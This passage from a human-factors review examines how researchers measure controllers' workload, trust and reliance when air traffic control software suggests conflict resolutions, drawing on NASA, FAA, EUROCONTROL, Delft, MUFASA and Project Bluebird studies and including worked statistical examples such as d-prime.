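The conversion also removes information about absolute workload. If Q was close to overload in the last run and P was comfortable, their scores don't show it. Someone who alternates between 2 and 3 gets the same scores as someone who alternates between 2 and 9. Researchers therefore also need the original ratings to know whether a system is safe to use.

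### Secondary tasks and signals from the body

Another approach is to give the controller a second, less important task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. However, the second task adds work, and a controller may ignore it for reasons other than workload. Response times to the keypad prompts can be used in the same way. Hah and colleagues told controllers to put traffic first, and they answered the prompts more slowly as traffic grew.

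Sensors can monitor controllers continuously without requiring them to answer questions. Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, and the intervals between beats become more regular. But talking, moving and stress also affect the heart, and controllers talk for much of their shift.

Eye trackers record pupil size and how often a person blinks. Navia and colleagues tested both measures on 24 university students with no air traffic control experience, who each worked six 16-minute scenarios with either six or twelve aircraft. The students' pupils were larger and they blinked less when there were twelve aircraft. The effect of traffic, measured as partial eta squared (the share of variation one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain), was 0.80 for workload ratings during the run, 0.67 for blinks and 0.38 for pupil size. Blink rate and pupil size together accounted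 for up to 94% of the variation in reported workload.

However, pupil size changed very little. Pupils averaged 3.44 mm with twelve aircraft and 3.41 mm with six, a difference about a tenth of the standard deviation between people (0.32 mm). A pupil measurement therefore means little without the same person's measurements at other times. Pupils also respond to light, so the researchers tested everyone in a windowless room with constant lighting.

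Brain measurements have similar problems. Borghini and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 professional controllers in Toulouse, but technical problems left usable data from only 17. Their workload index divides the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves further back. Each controller worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with automation that malfunctioned. The brain measures were more closely linked to one another when the controllers performed best. The study doesn't show how suggestions affect workload, because the conflict solver changed aircraft speeds by itself instead of proposing changes, and several other tools were switched on and off along with it. All the controllers also worked the three phases in the same order, so tiredness and practice could have affected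 the comparison.

Some researchers want to use these signals to adjust the automation while the controller works, which is the aim of *DMG-GCN*, a 2026 paper on reading workload from brain activity. The software would first have to distinguish underload from overload. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 articles and concluded that current monitoring systems don't do this reliably. If the software misclassified boredom as overload, it might take over more of the work and make the controller even less attentive.

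### Suggestions at one, two and three times the traffic

The largest reduction in workload comes from Homola's 2007 experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center. The nine participants were four retired controllers, four recent aviation graduates with pilot experience and one student preparing for controller training. They managed two combined sectors with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time. Conflicts rose faster than traffic, from about 8 per run to about 32 and then to between 61 and 73.

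In the "manual" condition, the software found the conflicts and let participants test a new route before sending it, but they had to think of the route themselves. In the "interactive" condition, they could also ask for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. Each participant worked every combination of traffic and condition twice, for 30 minutes at a time. In a third, fully automatic condition, the software resolved the conflicts alone.

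| Traffic | Average workload, manual (1–7) | Average workload, interactive (1–7) | Separation losses per run, manual | Separation losses per run, interactive | Separation losses per run, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 2.57 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Triple | 5.12 | 2.88 | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.5 |

Across the three traffic levels, suggestions significantly reduced workload (partial eta squared of 0.82, calculated from Homola's statistics). Most of the difference came from triple traffic, the only level at which average ratings differed significantly. At normal traffic, participants already rated their workload near the bottom of the scale, so suggestions could hardly have lowered their ratings.

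The averages probably understate the difference at triple traffic because Homola excluded one retired controller, who gave up during both manual runs at that level. When all nine participants rated their peak workload afterwards, their ratings averaged 6.94 out of 7 for the manual runs and 4.89 for the interactive runs.

Other features of the experiment made suggestions look better than they might in real operations. Participants didn't have to talk to pilots or hand over aircraft, and every clearance went by data link. Homola also told them to trust the conflict detection completely, so they didn't need to look for missed conflicts or false alarms. Only four of the nine participants had worked as controllers. Even with suggestions, participants lost separation about four times per run at triple traffic.

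The automatic condition has no workload ratings because nobody was controlling the traffic. If the automation went into service, someone would presumably have to supervise it, and the experiment can't show how demanding or dull that would be.

### The FAA's test with working controllers

Hah and colleagues tested suggestions in a more realistic setting and found no significant change in workload. Twelve current controllers from American en-route centres worked in pairs, one as radar controller and the other as radar associate, in two high-altitude sectors of the Kansas City centre. In each 50-minute run, traffic rose from 33% to 150% of the level at which the FAA warns its traffic managers about a busy sector. The controllers spoke to pilots by radio, and only 30% of the aircraft had data link.

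The pairs worked without suggestions, with suggestions for the associate only, and with suggestions for both. Even without suggestions, the controllers had a conflict probe and menus that showed which levels, headings and speeds were free of conflicts. The suggestions could therefore add less than they could have on a basic radar screen.

Workload ratings rose steeply with traffic but hardly differed between the three arrangements. The published statistics imply a partial eta squared of 0.96 for time within the run, over which traffic rose, and 0.10 for the availability of suggestions. A study of twelve people could easily fail to detect a real effect of 0.10. The controllers' response times on the keypad did differ significantly between the arrangements, so there may be a difference in workload that the ratings did not capture.

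Forehead sensors on some controllers estimated the blood oxygen level at the front of the brain. The level stayed roughly flat up to about ten aircraft, then rose with each increase in traffic. Overall, it didn't differ between the arrangements. For most comparisons, the data favoured "no difference" by about three to one, but each comparison included only six or seven people.

One comparison did favour suggestions. In the runs with suggestions, radar controllers had lower oxygen levels just before they typed a change of altitude. This is weak evidence, because the suggestions appeared in menus opened with the mouse, not when controllers typed. The analysis also treated well over a hundred commands per arrangement as separate observations, although they came from only a few people.

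The suggestions did lead controllers to act earlier. Hah and colleagues included 22 conflicts that would certainly have led to a loss of separation. On average, controllers gave the decisive clearance 6.4 minutes ahead without suggestions, 9.0 minutes ahead when the associate had them, and 8.5 minutes ahead when both controllers did. Acting earlier allows smaller changes of course, as in the crossing encounter, but aircraft in the simulation didn't fly shorter distances.

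Perhaps the controllers used the effort they saved to act sooner, which would explain why their workload stayed the same. Another possible explanation is that they needed more practice. All of them said they had received too little training, and their workload ratings fell over the test days, more steeply with suggestions than without. Hah and colleagues expect that a longer experiment would have shown lower workload with suggestions, but three days of testing aren't enough to establish that.

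The two American experiments also had different results on when suggestions are useful. Homola's participants used them more as traffic grew, while some of the FAA's controllers said suggestions were less useful when traffic was very busy. Differences in the tools and the task may explain this. Most of the FAA's controllers thought the menus had too much information and choosing a solution took too many steps, and they also had to handle radio calls and coordination.

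### Help only when a controller's decisions make things worse

If suggestions take effort to use, one option is to show them only when the controller needs them. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tried this at Delft University of Technology in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*. Their system checked for decisions that would create more work later, whereas most adaptive systems react when workload has already risen.

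Suppose a participant turns B left to avoid A and puts it on course for a third aircraft. The software counts the pairs of aircraft that will lose separation within five minutes, before and after the turn. It then compares the change with those from four alternatives: turning A left, A right, B left or B right. If the participant's decision adds more conflicts than the best of these, the software labels it "self-complicating".

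In different runs, the software began offering suggestions after one, two or three such decisions and continued for 30 seconds at a time. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion before the software carried it out. They also worked one run without this support.

The participants were 18 students and staff members, none of them professional controllers. The researchers excluded two who performed much worse than the rest. Each run lasted 15 minutes at twice normal speed, with about 11 aircraft in the sector and nine conflicts built in. Participants could only turn aircraft.

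The support lowered the task load. When it came on sooner, participants created fewer new conflicts (partial eta squared of 0.54, calculated from the published statistics) and gave fewer heading instructions (0.32). But their workload didn't change significantly. Workload ratings during the run, converted to within-person scores, were slightly lower when suggestions came on after one decision. The weighted Task Load Index showed no clear pattern. As in the worked example above, mental demand fell slightly while effort and frustration rose.

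In questionnaires, participants said the system helped reduce their workload, but often complained that it interfered with their plans. Some had knowingly put two aircraft on course for a later conflict, intending to turn one of them again in time to avoid it. The software treated each turn as final, so it tried to correct these turns. IJtsma and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with professionals, who probably plan further ahead.

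### How checking uses up the time saved

An automated suggestion saves the controller from searching for a solution, but not necessarily from the work of understanding it. Controllers who think of a solution themselves have usually checked much of it along the way. For example, a controller might choose to turn an aircraft left after seeing that the airspace there is empty. If the software suggests the same turn, the controller still has to find out what is on the left, what the next sector will receive and when the aircraft can return to its route.

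A rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a controller needs *f* seconds to find and check a solution alone and *c* seconds to judge a suggestion, and issues a share *p* of the suggestions. After a rejection, the controller has to find a solution anyway. The average time with suggestions is then *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is shorter than *f* only if

*c* < *p* × *f*.

If finding a solution takes 20 seconds, controllers who issue 46% of suggestions, as in NASA's 2012 trial, save time only if they judge each one within about 9 seconds. At 85%, roughly the acceptance rate in Delft, the limit is 17 seconds. This calculation assumes that the controller hasn't started on the problem. If they already have a plan, judging the suggestion is extra work. The calculation also ignores any help they get from a suggestion they reject.

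Hah and colleagues describe a poor suggestion that slowed a controller down. Westbound flights normally cruise at even thousands of feet and eastbound flights at odd ones, but the software did not apply this rule. The controller opened a menu, saw an unsuitable level at the top, opened a second menu, chose another level and sent it. This took 32 seconds, and the researchers estimate that a correct first suggestion would have saved about 20 seconds.

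Controllers have to check even good suggestions and accept or reject them. In Delft, participants gave fewer heading instructions with support, but their total number of actions didn't fall when the researchers counted the clicks to accept or reject suggestions. Handing whole flights to software that works in parallel with the controller is meant to avoid this repeated checking.

Controllers can also save time by checking less. At triple traffic, Homola's participants used the tool about 105 times in 30 minutes, or once every 17 seconds. They changed or rejected 3% of its solutions, compared with 9% at normal traffic, even though they rated the solutions less acceptable (5.7 out of 7, compared with 6.6). Homola suggests that they may have accepted the solutions out of necessity. If so, their workload was lower partly because they had no time to look for anything better.

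## How trust and reliance are measured

Participants in Homola's triple-traffic runs refused fewer solutions, although the acceptability ratings suggested they would refuse more. Researchers therefore need to measure people's opinions of a tool separately from their use of it.

Researchers distinguish trust, reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses Lee and See's definition of trust, which is the most common. Trust is a person's attitude that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the software's output, whatever the person thinks of it. Acceptance is a single decision about one suggestion. Trustworthiness is how far the software deserves trust.

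In the crossing encounter, a controller with a low opinion of the software might accept "turn B left 15 degrees" because they had already chosen that turn. The software would record an acceptance, even though the suggestion didn't affect the controller's decision. A colleague who likes the software might reject the same turn because of traffic in the next sector.

Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) point out in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (ATM is air traffic management) that people can trust a system too much or too little, and that they are right to distrust an unreliable one. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches the system's trustworthiness, so they can't judge calibration only from controllers' answers about how much they trust the system.

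### The Jian, Bisantz and Drury questionnaire

The most widely used trust questionnaire dates from 2000. It builds on *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, who grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) lists all 12. Five statements, such as "I am wary of the system", express distrust, and seven, such as "The system is dependable", express trust. People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

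To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, and then average all 12 numbers:

trust score = [sum of the 7 trust ratings + sum of (8 − rating) for the 5 distrust statements] ÷ 12.

Two controllers with different attitudes can get the same score. If one answers 4 to everything, the score is 48 ÷ 12 = 4. If another gives every trust statement a 5 and the distrust statements 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, the reversed ratings are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the score is (35 + 13) ÷ 12 = 4. The first controller has no strong opinion, while the second thinks the software is fairly dependable and is also quite wary of it, which is a sensible attitude to a tool that is usually right.

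Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested this in an online study, in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then filled in the questionnaire. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, but separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. McGrath and colleagues also found that the statements formed two groups, although the "wary" statement belonged partly to both. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust would preserve the difference between the two controllers described above.

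Scores on the questionnaire reflect how well an AI application performs. In one of McGrath and colleagues' studies, 270 people read short scenarios in which AI applications had worked well or badly. A virtual assistant that had given good advice scored 5.0 on average, compared with 3.4 for one that had given bad advice. McGrath and colleagues also made a three-statement version for repeated use, because 12 questions are too many to answer every few minutes while working.

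The scale has other problems. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that it pushes answers towards positive ratings. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), from George Mason University, rates the scale's development at 46% against a checklist of good practice, partly because the scale's creators never defined trust. Researchers also often reword the statements to suit their system and rarely check that the new version still works. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) describes how easily such changes undermine a validated survey.

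Human–automation trust scales may need different wording for controllers. One statement in the original scale is that the system behaves "in an underhanded manner", and it's hard to say what that would mean for a conflict probe. *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* describes a modified version of the scale, made because the field had no validated scale tested on controllers.

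### EUROCONTROL's trust index

EUROCONTROL had tried to fill that gap earlier with the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). SHAPE was its project on how controllers and automation work together. Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) explain in the *Measures* volume of *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* that they avoided the Jian scale partly because its emotional wording could influence people negatively. In the version they tested, controllers rated their overall trust from 0 to 100% before and after a session. They also rated seven aspects of trust: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. Another part measured how they divided their trust among the tool, other equipment, pilots, colleagues and themselves.

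Four controllers tried the index in a simulation in November 2000, and another twenty tried it in December. The twenty completed it but objected to the main question. They saw trust as yes or no, and a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them. They said their *confidence* in a tool, rather than their trust, varied from one situation to the next. In a follow-up questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trust automation or don't, and 78% agreed that they have various degrees of confidence in it.

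Just over half of the controllers said they would use a tool only if it met a minimum level of reliability, which they put between 99.95% and 100%. Their answers about how often a tool could acceptably fail included "never" and once in 100,000 interactions. The kind of failure mattered more to them than the number. They could forgive a tool for missing a complicated conflict between merging aircraft, but they would stop trusting it if it missed a single head-on conflict. The psychologist Neville Moray suggested asking controllers how many failures they had actually experienced in the past month, to see whether their limits came from experience or wishful thinking.

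The trial also showed that researchers can easily misread what controllers do. Some controllers ignored the conflict probe because they didn't trust it and others because they didn't find it useful, but a usage log would look the same for both groups. Technical faults in the simulator also distorted the trust ratings by lowering controllers' opinion of everything they were using.

Goillau and colleagues published the index before anyone had compared its scores with how controllers used the tools, and they recommended making that comparison in a later simulation. EUROCONTROL revised the SHAPE questionnaires in 2007.

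### Do trust ratings predict reliance?

In research on automation generally, people who report more trust in a system don't rely on it much more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this shows that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in use. The journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), reaches the same conclusion.

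By contrast, in the study by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's *intentions* to use an AI application. The participants had read a story and answered several questionnaires in a row. Asking people whether they would use a tool is evidently a poor substitute for watching them use it.

The individual correlations behind Patton's average ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from only six people. Differences in how people use rating scales, like those between controllers P and Q in the workload example, would also weaken any correlation across people. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust and use generally rose together. Trust ratings may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of a tool with the same controllers than for predicting which controllers will use it.

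Reliance also includes what people do when the software gives no alert. Patton separates agreeing with an alert from agreeing with the absence of one. A controller who stops scanning part of the sector because the conflict probe has flagged nothing there is relying on it heavily, but counting accepted suggestions would not measure this.

### Measuring what controllers do

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts trust measures into what people report, what they do and how their bodies respond. In trials of automated suggestions, researchers can combine the first two by asking controllers to rate their agreement with the suggestion, for example from 0 to 100, after each decision. If a controller accepts a suggestion but gives it a low rating, this suggests that they accepted it reluctantly. However, rating takes time, and people may adjust their ratings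 to justify their decisions.

Researchers can record response times without questioning controllers. Goillau and colleagues suggested that these times might indicate trust, if researchers could establish the link. That is difficult because a controller who quickly clicks on "turn B left 15 degrees" may trust the software, have already planned the turn or be too busy to check. Slow responses are also ambiguous, since the controller may have been checking carefully or talking on the telephone.

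Edits show more exactly where the controller and the software disagree. For example, a controller who increases aircraft B's turn from 15 to 20 degrees has kept the plan and added margin. If a controller repeatedly makes this kind of edit, the software's margins are probably too small for that person, which a count of acceptances would not show.

Researchers can measure whether a suggestion changes decisions by asking people for their own choice first, then showing them the suggestion and counting how often they switch. This works well with still pictures of traffic, but in a running simulation the aircraft keep moving while the controller answers. Choosing first may also make people more attached to their own solution.

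Eye trackers can show how often a controller checks the software or the traffic behind its suggestion. In the eye-tracking studies that Patton reviewed, people who reported more trust looked less (an average correlation of −0.31). This correlation is stronger than the one between trust and use, but it comes from only a few samples.

Think-aloud sessions can capture the controller's reasons, which none of these measures does. In these sessions, people describe their thoughts as they work or watch. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) used this method with controllers who were observing Hawk and Falcon. The method suits watching better than controlling because controllers already talk to pilots for much of their shift.

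### Fieldwork in operations rooms

Researchers can also study tools that controllers already use with real traffic. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers, and talked with college instructors.

The controllers had learned where their tools were weak. One described a tool that, whenever an aircraft needed to climb, flagged many conflicts, at least half of which "were never conflicts". The skill was in picking out the real ones. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but knew of situations where it had caught them out. Controllers shared this knowledge with colleagues on their shift team, and different teams used the same tools in different ways.

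Procter and Rouncefield conclude that trust has "contours", meaning that the same person trusts a tool more in some situations than in others. The controllers who told EUROCONTROL that trust was a yes-or-no matter also said their confidence varied with the situation, so the two groups may be describing the same behaviour in different words. A single trust score averages over these differences between situations, which both groups thought important.

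*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), by the same researchers, describes how controllers check a tool they doubt. Controllers compare it with other tools, use what they know about how it works and watch for unusual cases in which it has failed before. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

Fieldwork can reveal habits that nobody would think to ask about in a questionnaire, but not how often they lead to mistakes. A controller who believes they are good at dismissing false alarms may sometimes dismiss a real one, and an observer in the operations room may not know which alarms were real.

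### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Researchers can measure this kind of accuracy if they know which suggestions are good. Suppose the software makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are sound and 10 are unsafe. Controllers R, S and T respond as follows:

| Controller | Sound suggestions accepted (of 90) | Unsafe suggestions accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
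| R | 90 | 10 | 100% | None shown |
| S | 80 | 1 | 81% | 2.5 |
| T | 73 | 8 | 81% | 0.04 |

Controller R has the highest acceptance rate and issues ten unsafe clearances. Controller S accepts fewer suggestions and issues one unsafe clearance. Controller T has the same acceptance rate as S but accepts eight unsafe suggestions and rejects 17 sound ones.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The measure, *d′* ("d-prime"), compares the share of sound suggestions that a controller accepts with the share of unsafe ones:

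*d′* = *z*(share of sound suggestions accepted) − *z*(share of unsafe suggestions accepted).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. For S,

*d′* = *z*(80/90) − *z*(1/10) = 1.22 − (−1.28) = 2.50.

The theory assumes each suggestion gives the controller an impression of how safe it is. Sound suggestions look safer on average than unsound ones, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The controller accepts any suggestion that looks safer than a personal threshold. *d′* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. When *d′* is 0, the groups overlap completely and the controller is in effect guessing. When it is 2.5, they overlap only a little.

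R accepted every suggestion, so both shares are 100%, *z* is infinite and the formula has no defined result. But because R accepted the same share of both kinds, the record contains no evidence that R could tell them apart.

*d′* also separates skill from caution. If S became stricter and accepted only 1% of unsafe suggestions, with the same *d′* of 2.5, S would accept only about 57% of the sound ones. The overall acceptance rate would fall from 81% to about 51%, even though S would be just as good at judging suggestions as before. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which *d′* does not measure. Rejecting a sound suggestion may add half a minute of work, while accepting an unsafe one could put two aircraft too close together.

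The acceptance rate also depends on the quality of the software's suggestions. If 30 of the 100 suggestions were unsafe and S judged them as before, S would accept about 65. NASA's controllers implemented 46% of the solutions they saw in 2012, but it is impossible to tell whether that is too low without knowing how many of the others were unsuitable.

*d′* also has practical problems. With ten unsafe suggestions, one more mistake by S would lower it from 2.5 to 2.1. Good software makes few unsafe suggestions, so researchers have to plant some, as they do in experiments with faulty automation. Somebody also has to decide which suggestions are unsafe. An 11-degree turn for B keeps it the legal 5 miles from A if the forecast is perfect, but a NATS instructor might well mark the turn as a failure to ensure separation.

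### Testing whether the software deserves trust

Project Bluebird, which developed Hawk and Falcon, uses instructors to judge the software itself. Its Machine Basic Training adapts the five-month course that new NATS trainees take before they specialise. Carvell and colleagues developed it over a year, with 15 workshops for controllers and instructors. It includes about 30 practice exercises that programs can run any number of times. Three test exercises are hidden from the programs, as they are from human trainees.

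In the test, the program controls traffic alone for three runs of 30 minutes. An instructor watches and writes a report on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination, grading each as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether the program is satisfactory in each area. It must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail a program, but a pattern of errors may. The test leaves out radio communication because the programs send their instructions directly to the simulator.

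To see whether instructors agree on the grades, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by software. At least seven instructors graded each one independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. This is almost the same finding, since with seven instructors a W of 0.64 implies an average correlation of 0.58. Both figures were far higher than when the researchers shuffled the grades at random. Instructors agreed about as well on the software as on the trainees.

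A correlation of 0.59 is respectable for judgements of this kind, but one instructor could still grade a particular run noticeably more strictly than another. By the standard formula for combining judges, the average grade from seven instructors would have a reliability of about 0.91, but the ordinary test uses one instructor per run, with the assessor as a check.

The assessor's final grades were:

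| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling technique | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon, which searches for the best flight paths mathematically, passed coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit levels a fixed requirement. Hawk follows rules drawn partly from interviews with controllers, and it got better grades for technique in the individual runs because instructors recognised its methods. Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments to revise it, so the August result may partly reflect how well they corrected known faults.

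The written reports are probably more useful than the grades, because they show which situations a program handles badly. Controllers need to know this to decide when to check a suggestion closely. But the test covers only basic training, well short of a controller's licence, and a program that fails when working alone could still make useful suggestions to someone who can reject them.

Ninety minutes of traffic is also too little to reveal rare failures. Testers would need about 300,000 suggestions in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in 100,000 suggestions, the limit that some of EUROCONTROL's controllers named. NASA's 2012 simulation displayed 43 solutions per run, and at that rate the test would take nearly 7,000 runs. Computers could generate that many runs without human controllers, but instructors couldn't grade them all, so testers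 would need a reliable definition of "unsafe" that software could apply.

### Small groups, short trials and no real danger

Trials with controllers are small because working controllers are scarce and expensive. Collecting many decisions from each controller doesn't make up for this, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. NASA's 258 displayed solutions in 2012 came from five radar controllers, or about 52 each. If the correlation between any two decisions by the same controller were only 0.1, the 258 would contain about as much information as 43 independent decisions. Participants are often volunteers, who may be more interested in new tools than their colleagues are.

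Most trials last days, and the simulations that EUROCONTROL used for its trust index lasted weeks at most. The controllers in Procter and Rouncefield's fieldwork had learned their tools' weaknesses through long use and from each other, which a short trial can't reproduce. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real automation system, similarly criticizes laboratory research on trust because participants are often novices, some kinds of trust need time to develop, and laboratory rewards only stand in for real ones.

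In a simulation, nobody can die and no controller can lose their job. One of EUROCONTROL's controllers pointed out that after a real accident, a judge would ask why they had relied on a tool they didn't trust. Goillau and colleagues therefore suspect that controllers accept tools in simulations that they would refuse to rely on in real life. Moray disagreed, having found no difference between how British military controllers worked in the simulator and with real aircraft. Both could be right, since controllers might handle traffic the same way in a simulator and still be more willing to try an unfamiliar tool there.

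## Why controllers reject suggestions that would work

Even in simulators, controllers refuse many suggestions that would keep aircraft safely apart. Some refusals are due to extra work, as in NASA's 2012 trial, but controllers also refuse suggestions that take only a click. Most conflicts have several good solutions, and a controller who is about to turn one aircraft may see no reason to turn the other instead.

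Conformance is how closely a suggestion matches what the individual controller would have done. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) separates matching a controller's solution from matching the reasoning behind it. In the crossing encounter, a controller might turn B, the northbound aircraft, left because A will soon descend towards its destination and should stay on its route. Software that copies the solution learns to turn the northbound aircraft left, while software that copies the reasoning learns not to turn whichever aircraft is about to descend. Both would suggest the same turn here, but if B were about to descend instead of A, only the software that copies the reasoning would turn A.

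The reasoning is hard to observe, though, because a recording shows that B turned left but not why, and controllers often struggle to explain their solutions. Westin expects matching the reasoning to help most where people agree on what makes a solution good, because software could then apply the controller's criteria more consistently than the controller does. Where people don't agree, he sees more value in matching the solution, as most experiments have done.

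### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Researchers who built software to solve conflicts the way controllers do could never be sure that its solutions matched what controllers would choose. The European research project MUFASA avoided this problem by replaying controllers' own decisions as "automated" suggestions, without using any conflict-solving software.

The 16 participants came from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve worked en-route traffic, three were en-route trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week they each handled 16 two-minute scenarios without suggestions, at four times normal speed. Every scenario contained one planned conflict. The researchers made the 16 scenarios by rotating each of four designs into four versions, and renamed the waypoints so that nobody would recognise the repeats. All the aircraft flew at the same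 level, so controllers could use only turns and speed changes.

The same controllers returned in the fourth week to try what they believed was an automated aid. Half of the time, it suggested the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half of the time, it suggested a colleague's solution, which moved a different aircraft, used a different type of clearance or turned the aircraft the other way. Every suggestion would have solved the conflict. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond to each one. They said afterwards that they hadn't recognised any of their own solutions.

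| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings, but they still rejected 64 of the 256 replays of those solutions, or one in four. (TU Delft's project page, *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, gives 61, or 23.8%.) The results cover 512 suggestions, or 32 per controller, although Westin describes only 16 scenarios with suggestions. Perhaps the controllers worked each scenario twice.

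The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that controllers didn't fully evaluate suggestions under time pressure, and several said they examined conflicts less when they were busy. Homola's participants may also have examined conflicts less at triple traffic.

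Half of the suggestions used control by consent, and the other half used control by exception. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, note that in various fields people accept automation less when it has more authority. The controllers at Shannon showed no such difference, but the test was weak because the two forms of control differed only if a suggestion expired, and controllers seldom let that happen.

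Comparing how often controllers accept their own solutions with how often they accept their colleagues' could exaggerate the benefit of conformance. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict by turning aircraft B and four by turning aircraft A. When they are shown their own solutions, 75% of them see B turned. A colleague's solution has to differ from the controller's own, so only 25% see B turned when they are shown one. If turning B is better, all the controllers might accept it 80% of the time and accept turning A 40% of the time. They would then accept 70% of their own solutions and 50% of their colleagues', even if personal style played no part.

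Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts may have favoured some solutions. Researchers could test this by comparing acceptance of a single solution between controllers who had chosen it themselves and controllers who hadn't.

### Why controllers refused their own solutions

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three explanations for why controllers reject suggestions that would work. Controllers might be inconsistent, they might distrust advice from a machine, or the display might not show them the reason for a suggestion.

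To test consistency, the researchers asked 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees, to solve the same conflict four times, again disguising it. The two aircraft flew at the same speed and crossed at right angles, as in the crossing encounter, so no solution was obviously best.

Whether a controller looked consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution:

| What the researchers compared | Result among 14 controllers |
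|---|---|
| Which aircraft the controller moved | 6 kept to one aircraft |
| Direction of the turn, for either aircraft | 7 kept turning right, 1 kept turning left |
| Aircraft and direction together | 3 kept turning the same aircraft right |
| Whether the aircraft they moved first passed in front of or behind the other | 7 kept to behind, 4 kept to in front, 3 did each twice |

In the last row, 11 of the 14 controllers appear consistent, but about nine would appear so by chance. With two options and four attempts, anyone who didn't split evenly chose the same option at least three times, and a person tossing a coin would do that 62.5% of the time. Ten controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one of the researchers' definitions, which is better evidence of consistency, though having several definitions made a match more likely.

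Controllers also didn't always know their own habits. Seven of them consistently sent the same aircraft behind the other. When the researchers asked how they preferred to solve the conflict, nobody named that arrangement and four named the opposite.

Westin later analysed the unaided solutions from this study and MUFASA together. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind another, but not in details such as the turn direction or exact heading. A replay that copies every detail can therefore differ from what the same controller would do a few weeks later.

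A rough calculation shows how much this inconsistency could matter. Suppose a controller uses a favourite solution three times out of four and one alternative the rest of the time. A replay will then differ from the controller's current choice in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases. If the controller refuses these differing replays as often as the Shannon controllers refused colleagues' solutions (43%), they will refuse about 16% of their own solutions, even if they accept every replay that matches. On these assumptions, inconsistency would explain well over half of the refusals at Shannon, but not all of them.

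### A colleague's advice or a computer's

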